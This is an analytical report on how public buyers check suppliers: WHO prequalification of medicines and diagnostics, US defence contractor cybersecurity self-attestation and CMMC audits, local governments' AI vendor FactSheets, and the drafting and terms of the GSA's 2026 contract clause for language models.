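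If a vaccine maker breaks the rules, WHO can monitor it more closely, advise UN agencies to suspend purchases, or remove the vaccine from the list. It can also publish a notice of concern to warn the maker's other customers.

Buyers sometimes add their own checks. *AMFm medicines testing* describes a malaria programme in which the Global Fund required tests before shipment. An independent laboratory chose the batches at random and an independent agent took the samples, so the maker could not pick its best tablets.

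### Who pays

Donors pay for most of WHO's prequalification work, and manufacturers pay for the rest. WHO began charging for medicine assessments in 2013 because donations no longer covered the cost, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO now charging fees for drug prequalification, raising access fears* (2013). RAPS's *WHO to add $20m in industry fees* reports that a wider fee system was due to start in 2017 and was meant to raise about $20 million a year, or half of the programme's costs.

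Fees may have raised much less. A later estimate in Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification* puts the budget at $30 million to $40 million a year, with about 30 percent, or $9 million to $12 million, from fees. About half the budget came from Unitaid, an agency that funds new treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and 20 percent from the Gates Foundation.

UNICEF, Gavi and the Global Fund also contribute money to the WHO department that runs prequalification, so the buyers partly fund the assessor they rely on. Vaccine makers pay before the assessment starts, so WHO gets the fee whether or not the vaccine passes. Annual fees for listed products create a slightly greater conflict of interest, because WHO loses that income when it removes a product. But at $4,400 a year for a medical device, the fee is probably too small to influence a decision.

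### How purchasing rules give the list its force

Under an older version of the Global Fund's policy, grant money "may only be used" to buy HIV, tuberculosis and malaria medicines that meet its quality standards. Under the current rules, in the Global Fund's *Invitation to Manufacturers* (2026), a medicine normally qualifies if WHO has prequalified it or a regulator that WHO recognises as strict has approved it. A company that fails to get WHO prequalification can therefore still try the US FDA. Governments can still buy other products with their own money if national rules allow it.

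A strict rule could leave patients without a medicine if no product qualifies. The Global Fund therefore has a temporary route, in which an Expert Review Panel weighs the risks and benefits of using an unlisted medicine. The route is mainly for medicines that have fewer than two qualifying products on the world market, or whose qualifying makers can't meet demand. In most cases, the maker must already have applied to WHO or a strict regulator. The factory must also have passed an inspection.

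The panel's permission is temporary, and it lasted 12 months under the rules that Aidspan described in 2009. The time limit gives the maker a reason to finish the full assessment, as it does with Germany's trial listings. In 2025 the panel carried out 20 reviews of medicines, plus seven to deal with a shortage of the main ingredient of rifampicin, a tuberculosis drug.

The Global Fund shares the panel's advice with other buyers, including UNICEF, Unitaid and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). It also combines many countries' orders through a pooled purchasing service. A maker therefore needs to satisfy only one assessor to reach many customers.

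The buyers' influence on the market varies widely by product and is greatest for vaccines, which account for nearly half of donors' spending on prequalified products. According to WHO's report on 2025, more than 2.8 billion doses of prequalified vaccine were delivered to 99 countries.

WHO's list of prequalified medicines hardly matters outside the diseases that donors concentrate on. *Substandard and Falsified Antibiotics and Medicines against Noncommunicable Diseases* reports on 506 samples collected in Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Only one was a prequalified product, though three of the 13 types of medicine studied were eligible for prequalification.

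### The delistings of 2004

In 2004 WHO found that it could not trust some of the bioequivalence studies behind its list of HIV drugs, and products from three large Indian companies came off the list.

| Month in 2004 | Company | HIV products | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Cipla | 2 | WHO removed them |
| August | Ranbaxy | 3 | WHO removed them |
| November | Ranbaxy | 7 | The company withdrew them |
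| November | Hetero | 6 | The company withdrew them |

The list contained about 30 generic AIDS treatments at the time, according to Dawn's *Two AIDS drugs reinstated* (2004).

Inspectors had visited the contract laboratories and found what WHO called "serious discrepancies" between the original results and those in the dossiers, aidsmap reported. WHO had listed the drugs without such inspections. In August 2004 it still described such inspections as outside its standard procedure, according to Rediff's *WHO drops 3 Ranbaxy AIDS drugs* (2004).

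The inspections began under pressure from the United States, whose own AIDS programme favoured expensive brand-name drugs, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Tests lead to recall of cheap Aids drugs* (2004). American officials may have wanted the inspections for commercial as well as medical reasons, but the inspectors did find real problems.

After the findings, WHO still considered the drugs pure and stable, but no longer knew whether they delivered the right dose to the blood. It advised patients to switch to another prequalified product if they could and otherwise to keep taking the delisted one, because stopping treatment was more dangerous. Clayden's *Generic ARVs and WHO prequalification list* quotes this advice and adds that WHO recommended against switching to drugs it had never assessed.

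At least nine countries were using Ranbaxy's HIV drugs, and WHO acknowledged that some might struggle to replace them. MSF said it would switch where it could. In South Africa, Ranbaxy's partner company withdrew four products from sale and dropped out of the tender for the national treatment programme, leaving only two generic manufacturers bidding. Nigeria's government continued to insist that the delisted drugs were safe and effective, according to FDAnews' *Nigerian HIV/AIDS groups fear threat from de-listed ARVs*. Patients mainly faced a smaller choice of affordable drugs and uncertainty about the ones they were taking.

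The companies responded by checking their evidence and paying for new studies. After WHO sent a warning letter to all manufacturers, Hetero examined the laboratories it had used and found that they did not meet international standards. Cipla's two products returned to the list on 30 November, six months after their removal, supported by new studies that WHO had inspected. Ranbaxy also ran new trials, and aidsmap's *Ranbaxy says seven ARV products are back on WHO list* reports that seven of the company's products returned the following year.

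Sales to the Global Fund's grant recipients alone don't explain Ranbaxy's reaction. The recipients had spent at least $2 million of grant money on its drugs, which was little for one of India's leading generics manufacturers. But Ranbaxy also sold medicines in Europe, including to the NHS, and regulators in rich countries were reportedly asking it for more information. The damage to its reputation could have cost it far more than the lost aid orders. In terms of the first inequality in the opening section, most of what Ranbaxy stood to lose was probably the value of WHO's approval elsewhere.

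The case also shows that the threat has limits, because WHO could end new orders quickly but could not tell patients to stop taking the drugs.

### A maker of test kits loses its listing

A recent case was easier for the buyers. In October 2025 WHO inspected Meril Diagnostics, an Indian maker of malaria and HIV tests, because of specific concerns about the company. It found critical failings throughout the company's quality system and published a notice of concern on 19 December.

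The Global Fund's *Quality Assurance Information Notice for Health Products* (2026) describes what followed. The Fund took Meril's tests off its own list three days after the notice. It cancelled the unfilled orders in its pooled purchasing service and gave them to other makers, without financial loss. On 5 January 2026, WHO removed all four of Meril's prequalified tests and suspended its review of three more.

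A laboratory working with WHO had tested 29 batches of Meril's malaria kits over the previous year, and none had failed. The Global Fund had no reports of harm to patients either. WHO still thought the failings could lead to wrong diagnoses. Batch tests cover only the kits sampled, and a buyer that relied on them alone would have had no reason to stop buying. An inspection can reveal that a factory may not keep making good kits.

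WHO once retracted a suspension notice against Svizera, a maker of tuberculosis drugs, which accused the agency of acting in haste, according to Scrip's *The Curious Case Of WHO's Notice to Svizera*.

### Are listed products better?

Prequalified medicines fail quality tests much less often than other medicines. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified samples failed, compared with 29 of 48 other samples. In *Low Prevalence of Substandard and Falsified Antimalarial and Antibiotic Medicines*, a study of health facilities in southern Malawi, none of the 28 prequalified samples failed.

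These comparisons do not prove that WHO's checks improved the medicines, since good manufacturers are more likely to apply. This makes little difference to a buyer, because a list that only identifies good manufacturers is still useful. But a buyer should not trust everything a listed company sells. *Relationship between Prices and Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Manufacturers* stresses that a listing covers one product from one factory.

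It is harder to establish whether manufacturers invested in order to qualify. Those in low- and middle-income countries now produce more than 40 percent of prequalified medicines and half of prequalified vaccines. WHO credits the programme with raising their standards, though some might have improved anyway. The repeat studies by Cipla and Ranbaxy are clearer evidence, because the companies needed them to get back on the list.

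A listing can also open markets beyond the aid agencies. WHO runs a procedure for sharing its assessment reports with national regulators to speed up their own approvals, and regulators granted 198 registrations through it in 2025.

### Delay and cost

Medicines that WHO prequalified in 2025 took a median of 473 days to complete the process. WHO's own median assessment time was 175 days, so much of the wait probably came from companies answering questions and correcting problems. The process can be much faster when WHO relies on another regulator's work. It prequalified the first versions of the HIV drug lenacapavir in 36 days.

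Cost may be a bigger obstacle for small manufacturers. WHO's *Prequalification Procedure and Fees* sets the 2026 fee for a full assessment of a medical device at $18,700, on top of the annual fee. New studies and factory improvements can cost far more. Rethink Priorities considers it unclear whether the fees reduce access to medicines.

*A survey of nongovernmental organizations on their use of WHO's prequalification programme* found that small and medium-sized charities had difficulty negotiating purchases of prequalified medicines. They can use WHO's list for free, but they can't bargain with orders as large as the Global Fund's.

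### Dependence on donors

Independent assessments cited by WHO estimate that the programme saves $30 to $40 for every dollar spent, but it has long been short of money. Blaschke, Lumpkin and Hartman (2019), in *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030*, warned that the growing number of products was straining its resources.

Deep cuts in foreign aid made this worse in 2025. WHO reorganised itself that June, and the department responsible for prequalification lost 35 experienced staff. WHO still prequalified nine new vaccines and a record 13 diagnostic tests that year. But for many of the products it listed in 2025, manufacturers had applied before the cuts, so any slowdown may not appear until later.

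WHO's June 2026 draft would limit the number of vaccine applications in each round according to the resources available, so a maker could submit on time and still have to wait for the next round. The fee for assessing a device will rise by 10 percent in 2027. WHO is also reviewing its fees for all products, including mosquito nets and insecticides, whose makers have so far paid nothing. Meanwhile, WHO (2026) announced in September a major expansion of prequalification to more medical devices, including contraceptives and tuberculosis screening technology.

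WHO has always regarded prequalification as temporary and wants national regulators to take over. In 2025 Ethiopia became the ninth African country whose medicines regulator met WHO's standard for a stable, well-functioning system. Most countries are still far from that standard, and aid cuts could weaken prequalification before they reach it. If the agencies have less to spend, manufacturers will have less reason to pay for the studies, inspections and factory improvements that a listing requires.

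## Vendors' own statements versus audits: defence cybersecurity and local-government AI

WHO inspects drug factories because a manufacturer's dossier can be wrong. Many public buyers instead start by accepting vendors' self-attestation, which is cheap and quick. The US Department of Defense relied on it to protect military information on contractors' computers, and American cities and counties are now trying a similar approach with AI products. The department found that many contractors' statements were wrong, while the cities often get statements too vague to check.

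### What the defence audits found

The US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them keep sensitive but unclassified information on their own networks, where foreign governments try to steal it. Since 2016, these companies have had to meet 110 of the department's security requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The requirements include a second proof of identity at login and regular checks of network logs.

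At first the defence department took contractors' word that they met its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019 its inspector general audited nine of them and found many controls missing, including some of the most basic (Schoemaker 2024, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*). Larger checks also found gaps. A 2022 department report on audits of 117 suppliers identified hundreds of unmet requirements. If all 110 requirements applied to each supplier, the total was nearly 13,000, so the suppliers had met most of them, though an intruder may need only one gap. In a survey of 300 suppliers the same year, 70 percent claimed to comply based on a self-assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements.

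Some of these errors were probably honest. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the programme's outside assessors, had to meet the same 110 requirements itself. It admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice and government assessments that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report a gap to their managers may be reporting their own failure. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but its explanation is plausible, and it applies even to companies that don't intend to lie.

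Contractors that lie about their cybersecurity can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. In March 2025 the contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. According to the Justice Department, it had reported a security score of 104 out of 110. A consultant later told MORSECORP that its true score was −142, but the company left the old score in place for almost a year. The Cyber AB argues that the Act has not deterred contractors enough to make self-attestation reliable.

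### Certification, and the retreat from it

In 2020 the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would have required most suppliers to have an on-site check before they could win a contract. Private assessment firms were to do much of this work. Small businesses, about three-quarters of the department's suppliers, complained about the cost. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private firms would decide who could bid, which he considered the government's job. The department suspended its pilot of the first version in November 2021, according to the Federal Register. Its revised plan cut the number of vendors needing an outside audit by 65 percent, from 221,286 to 78,085.

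The revised programme has three levels. The table's last column shows the checks in force since July 2026, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC* page.

| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Planned check | Check in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | Yearly self-assessment | Yearly self-assessment |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | Private assessor every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
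| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors every three years | None under CMMC |

The department estimated that a self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year and certification about $37,000. The difference of $22,700 comes to almost $1.8 billion a year across 78,085 companies.

Neither figure includes the cost of putting the controls in place. The US Small Business Administration (SBA) estimates that the full cost for a small firm can reach $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 without one, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). By these figures, firms would still face about two-thirds of the cost if the department abolished outside assessments. The SBA's gap of $205,200 is about three times the extra assessment cost in the department's own figures over three years, possibly because companies prepare more thoroughly when they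 expect an outside assessor. Some of that preparation is useful security work and some is paperwork. The Cyber AB itself complains of having to write documents mainly to satisfy its assessors.

CMMC's first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relies on self-assessment. The second phase, due a year later, would have required many contractors to get outside certification. But on 13 July 2026 the department suspended it, citing the cost and a severe shortage of assessors.

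There were too few assessment firms. If 78,085 companies each needed a new certificate every three years, they would require about 26,000 assessments a year. The Cyber AB counts just over 110 assessment firms, so each would have to complete more than 230 a year, or nearly one every working day. About 2,000 contractors have obtained certificates since early 2025. According to ACRA's *Share Your Comments About CMMC Compliance*, the department described the gap as more than 100,000 companies for about 100 assessment firms.

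The department had some warning of this in March 2026, when GAO reported that the department had not worked out what to do if private firms could not carry out enough assessments. The Cyber AB expected capacity to be sufficient by the end of 2028, when the original rollout was due to finish. But an assessment firm has to train staff and pass its own security check before it earns anything, and it has less reason to invest if the buyer keeps suspending the requirement. The Cyber AB warns that the assessment industry could not survive another long pause. A buyer that wants outside audits therefore has to keep its plans steady for several years, which is difficult when its suppliers object and its leadership changes.

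### After the suspension

The department asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100. In September, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said more than half favoured the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). That is unsurprising, since contractors have to pay for the assessments. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the government, had called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity".

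Davies also objected that a certificate shows that a company complied on one day, while attackers keep changing their methods, and that CMMC did not cover the machinery on production lines. These are good objections, but they also apply to a self-assessment every three years. Davies acknowledged that the department still had to find a way to prove that contractors follow the rules. For now, the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government-led checks.

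Contractors' reported scores have reached a record high, but many contractors doubt that their own are accurate (Poireault, 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). Some are going ahead with certification anyway. In a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, most respondents had reached Level 2 certification or were still working towards it (MeriTalk, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Companies that answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on certification than most.

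Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. As of December 2026, the self-assessment phase is still the only one in force.

### FedRAMP: audits that lasted

The US government has had more success with outside audits of cloud services. The White House budget office set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) through a memo in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A vendor that wants to store government data in its cloud hires an accredited auditor, who sends a report to the vendor and the government. Officials then decide whether to authorise the service. Under the 2022 law, other agencies should normally presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate, so the vendor does not usually need a new one for each agency.

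Schoemaker argues that FedRAMP is more widely accepted because it involves fewer audits and officials make the final decision. Its auditors also examine a single product, whereas CMMC's assessors must examine a contractor's own systems and practices. A cloud vendor can spread the cost of one audit over many sales, but a machine shop that makes parts for one weapon can't. Schoemaker expects AI to resemble the cloud in this respect, because vendors will usually sell it as a distinct product.

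FedRAMP also causes problems for defence contractors. Under CMMC, a contractor must work out whether its IT provider legally counts as a cloud service and, if so, whether the service has a valid FedRAMP authorisation or equivalent security. The Cyber AB, which generally defends CMMC, says this area needs major reform.

### A questionnaire for AI vendors

A single city has far less buying power than the Pentagon, and often nobody on its staff can evaluate an AI system. In 2023, state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public-sector members. It wrote the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics including training data, performance and independent evaluations. More than 300 public bodies use the form. Vendors usually have to complete it to join the coalition, which publishes the answers in a searchable registry. The coalition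 mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the FactSheets on four topics, from 1 for little or no relevant information to 3 for substantive disclosure, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit. The scores measure how much the vendors disclosed, and the researchers did not test whether the claims were true.

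Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this topic. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". In another ten forms, vendors named the type of data, such as old project files from permit offices, but rarely said which places or people it came from.

The answers on performance were also poor. Vendors gave no results in 21 forms, although 18 of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. Vendors that gave numbers often did not say what they had tested. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

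If the figure holds, a city housing office that uses a chatbot with that accuracy to answer 10,000 questions a year will give about 1,000 wrong answers. The office can't tell whether the mistakes will concern opening hours or eviction deadlines, or whether the vendor tested the chatbot in any language other than English. It also can't compare the chatbot with a rival product, because none of the vendors reported results on a public dataset. Some vendors instead reported how much staff time their product saved, which is useful to a manager but doesn't measure errors.

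### Why vendors left so much out

Because the registry works as a marketplace, many vendors treated the form as advertising. They also worried about competitors, who can read the registry and use public-records laws to obtain what a vendor tells a government. One vendor said it would not want to disclose its methods because they were its competitive edge. These concerns are reasonable for a small company, but buyers need some of this information to judge risk.

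Other vendors did not have the information. Many build their products on another company's large model and don't know what data that company used. A city could reject every incomplete form and still not learn the answer, unless the vendor's contract with the model's developer gave the vendor a right to the information.

More detail would not help every buyer. Vendors and officials told Kuehnert and colleagues that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical answers. One city finance specialist wanted to know only whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked. Agencies often look for general security certificates instead. These can show that a vendor protects its data, but there is no comparable certificate for whether an AI system is biased or makes too many mistakes.

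The form also covers only some purchases. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) reports on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities. Staff often get AI tools without formal bidding, because the tools are free or cheap enough to buy with a government card. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already uses, sometimes without telling it. Palantir donated predictive policing software to New Orleans, and because the city paid nothing, the deal avoided its usual checks. Some council members did not know about it.

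### The case for keeping the form

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation. Buyers can use a vague answer to work out what to ask next. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through compulsory human review, so a city could ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that answered openly, though imperfectly, because it trusted the city not to use the form to catch it out.

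They advise the coalition not to certify products on FactSheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, pilot projects and tests. Governments could also share their experience of products they have bought. This would cost little and is probably the easiest of these ideas to adopt, since a city that has used a chatbot for a year knows things about it that the vendor won't put on a FactSheet.

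The argument is convincing for a city whose staff have time to ask follow-up questions, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the form's failings. The supporting evidence comes mostly from interviews with people who already work with the coalition, and the study did not measure whether their conversations led to fuller answers or better purchases.

### When a vendor's word is enough

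Self-attestation is usually enough when the buyer can easily check the vendor's claim and a mistake would do little harm. For example, a city considering an AI tool for checking permit applications can test it without an auditor by running it on last year's applications and comparing the results with its own decisions.

When a buyer can't check a claim itself, it has to compare the cost of an audit with the harm the audit might prevent. The department estimates that certification costs a contractor $22,700 a year more than self-assessment. If a breach would cause $5 million in damage, the audit is worth its cost if it reduces the yearly chance of a breach by about half a percentage point. For a $50,000 breach, the reduction would have to be 45 percentage points, which is hardly possible. Schoemaker therefore recommends reserving compliance audits of AI vendors for higher-risk systems.

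A buyer can also audit a random sample of vendors and punish those that lied, but the penalties may have to be very large. Suppose a contractor saves $200,000 by skipping some controls, and the department checks one in 50 contractors. A contractor that cares only about money will cheat unless the penalty exceeds $10 million, more than twice what MORSECORP paid. If the department checked one in ten, the threshold would fall to $2 million. Spot checks seem a sensible compromise while assessors are scarce, provided the department does enough of them.

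Penalties also work only if the vendor has made a specific claim. A buyer can penalise a contractor for falsely claiming to meet any of 110 listed requirements, but it cannot enforce a promise of "thoughtful design", which one vendor made in its FactSheet. The coalition could replace some of its open questions with narrower ones, such as asking for the error rate on a named public test. Vendors could answer many of these without revealing how their products work.

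Self-attestation is not enough when a false statement could cause serious harm that the buyer can't undo. Once a foreign government has copied a weapon's design, the defence department gains little by suing the contractor, so it needs an outside check before it hands over the design. Some researchers want third-party audits of frontier AI developers for a similar reason. Self-attestation is also not enough when the vendor doesn't know the answer to a buyer's question, as with a city supplier that builds on another company's model. The buyer then has to get the evidence from the model's developer or test the finished product itself.

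## The US government's 2026 contract clause for language models

Since 19 October 2026, new contracts for language models that US agencies sign through the General Services Administration (GSA) have given the government a right to test the product in use. GSA negotiates prices and terms with vendors, and agencies across the federal government order from its contracts. It can get good prices this way, such as the 40 percent discount on Anthropic's Claude models described in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Clause 552.239-7001 adds conditions on data, testing and changes to the model, so agencies do not have to negotiate them individually. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intends to use the clause in all its main government-wide contracts.

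GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent. It has not yet put the clause through formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out how these changes take effect. Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, may use the new language at once and must use it in new solicitations from the effective date. They may add it to an existing contract only with "appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor gets something in return. Some older AI contracts will therefore probably end without ever including the clause.

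### The budget office's memoranda

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that tell federal agencies how to buy and use AI. The memoranda bind only the agencies, so a vendor has no duty to follow an instruction in them until an agency writes it into a contract. The General Services Administration (GSA) clause makes several of OMB's instructions contractual duties for vendors.

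Two memoranda from April 2025 set the general rules. M-25-21 requires agencies to do AI impact assessments, and GSA's first draft required vendors to supply information for them. M-25-22 covers purchasing and directs agencies to write clear requirements that make it easy for vendors to offer the latest AI.

A third memorandum, from December 2025, carries out the presidential order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and political neutrality. Vendors must give agencies enough information to judge whether a model complies, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025).

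### The March draft

On 6 March 2026, GSA issued *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a draft for comment. The draft would have given the government a licence to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not have refused a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Vendors would have had to supply only American AI with no foreign components, and make "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles. The draft listed "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma.

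The ban on refusals could have removed safety measures. Suppose a vendor stops its model from writing working code for cyberattacks, and an agency wants such code for a lawful purpose. The vendor would have had to switch off any separate filter that blocked the code for the agency, but the draft did not require it to retrain a model that had learned to refuse. The law firm Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that vendors can't easily separate filters from trained refusals, and that nobody knew what counted as a discretionary policy. Yet the same draft required vendors to report changes that weakened their safety guardrails. GSA seems to have wanted vendors to keep guardrails but not to decide where they applied.

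The draft also made the contractor responsible for every company behind its product. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have been responsible for its model supplier's compliance, although it uses the model under a standard online agreement it can't negotiate.

### The June draft

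GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft limited the government's licence to the purposes of the contract and to the model's commercially available features. A vendor could presumably keep the refusals that come with its commercial product. GSA now asked vendors to "maximize" their use of models from US companies free of foreign control, instead of banning foreign AI. Vendors would not have to disclose source code, trade secrets or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

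The June draft was stricter on political neutrality. GSA dropped the reference to diversity, but vendors now had to "ensure" that they followed the principles, rather than only make commercial efforts to do so, as in March (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

GSA also wrote separate flow-down terms for four types of supplier: the model's developer, the company that hosts it, the company that adapts it to a task, and the company that delivers the finished product. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these terms could apply to companies that had not signed the government's contract.

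GSA received more than 75 comments on the draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors use somebody else's model and cannot make its provider cooperate. It asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when the provider refuses. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called the flow-down terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer may not know that a federal contractor uses its model. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to parts of the draft, including its treatment of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

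### The final text

GSA released the final clause on 28 September. The table shows how its main terms changed.

| Subject | March | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Those where a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Unbiased AI principles | Commercial efforts to follow them | Must follow them | Mostly gone, replaced by reasonable efforts to be accurate |
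| Suppliers | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for four roles | Terms reach subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's share of decommissioning costs | All reasonable costs | Capped, and only after written notice | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

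The final clause covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, which vendors might have treated as exempt under the June draft. It does not cover AI that a contractor's staff use only for internal work.

Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Tillipman, who had criticised the earlier drafts, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the old requirement technically and contractually unworkable. I think she is right about the technical problem. A vendor can check whether a model gives the correct date for a treaty, but there is no agreed test of whether its answers about tax policy are politically neutral.

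GSA could not drop the principles entirely, because the presidential order still binds agencies. Vendors must supply documents about the principles on request, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worries that officials could apply that label to anything they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also sees some room for political pressure on vendors, but much less than before.

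The narrower flow-down follows an argument Nvidia made over the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that a company now counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. This makes sense for protecting privacy, but less for safety. The clause covers a developer that runs its model on its own servers and receives an agency's questions, but if a contractor downloads the same model and runs it elsewhere, the developer never handles government data and has no duties under the clause. Yet the developer knows far more than the contractor about how it trained the model and what went wrong in testing.

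### Who checks, and what happens after a breach

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors". The contractor must make its best efforts to provide tools for testing the system as the agency's staff use it, according to the technology writer Zava (2026) in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. Testing the system in that form is valuable because a vendor's published results may come from the same model with different instructions or filters.

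Under this clause, the government checks models using its own tests. The March draft did not require it to show these tests to vendors. BSA, a software industry association, wanted agencies to use widely available tests instead. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked agencies to disclose their tests when they sign a contract. Ending a contract over a test the vendor has never seen seems unfair, but a vendor that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass. The June draft offered a reasonable compromise, in which the government would explain the basis of its finding and give the vendor a chance to fix the problem before termination.

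The clause sets no pass mark, so a poor result is not in itself a breach. An agency can still suspend the model if it dislikes the result.

GSA relies mainly on the vendor to report changes to the model. A contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes answers worse or less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm the contractor found. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may arrive long after the update.

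This is self-attestation, and it has the same weakness as Germany's rule for health apps. A contractor that runs no tests may have nothing to report. An agency can partly protect itself by repeating the same tests every week and looking for sudden changes.

Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. A late notice about weakened guardrails might itself be a violation that the contractor has to report. A contractor shows that it complies by supplying attestations from its subcontractors and records of the checks it made when choosing them. No outside auditor has to confirm any of this. If a contractor knowingly lied to get paid, the government might sue under the False Claims Act, as it did with MORSECORP over its cybersecurity score.

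The government's quickest remedy is to suspend the model, because it does not have to prove a breach first. Under the latest Claude agreement, agencies pay for what they use and have no minimum purchase, so a suspension would also stop payments. But if an agency's staff depend on the model, the vendor may doubt that the agency would suspend it for long.

If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor may also owe decommissioning costs, such as the cost of removing its system, up to 25 percent of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, that limit would be $100,000.

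For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps, sources and human access that the system records. The summary could help an agency work out what went wrong after an incident, but GSA cautions that it is "not a faithful explanation of the model’s internal reasoning".

### A model update that weakens refusals

Suppose a federal benefits office places a $2 million order for an assistant that drafts letters. The contractor has built it on another company's model. On 1 March that company updates the model without changing its name. The assistant used to refuse 95 percent of requests to write a fake official email asking for someone's bank details, and now it refuses 60 percent.

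The contractor runs its monthly tests on 12 March and notices the drop. It must notify the benefits office by 19 March. Staff could therefore have used the weaker version for 18 days without the contractor missing its deadline. If the contractor tested only twice a year, staff could have used it for months.

The office would be better protected if the developer had replaced the model with a named successor. The contractor would have to use reasonable efforts to give the office simultaneous access to both models for at least 30 days before the switch if the successor is a major version, or 15 days if it is a minor one. But if the developer controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

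After the notice arrives, the office can run its own fake-email tests and suspend the assistant the same day. It can ask for a fix or a return to the old version, though the contractor may need the developer's help to provide either.

Ending the contract is harder because the contractor may not have breached anything. It reported the problem on time, and the clause sets no minimum refusal rate. Federal contracts usually let the government terminate for its own convenience, but the office would then have to pay the full decommissioning cost, say $600,000. If the contractor had hidden the drop, the office would have a much better case for terminating for cause and could recover up to $500,000.

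The benefits office could have avoided much of this problem by writing a minimum refusal rate into its order. To do so, it would have needed to know in advance which refusals mattered and how to measure them.

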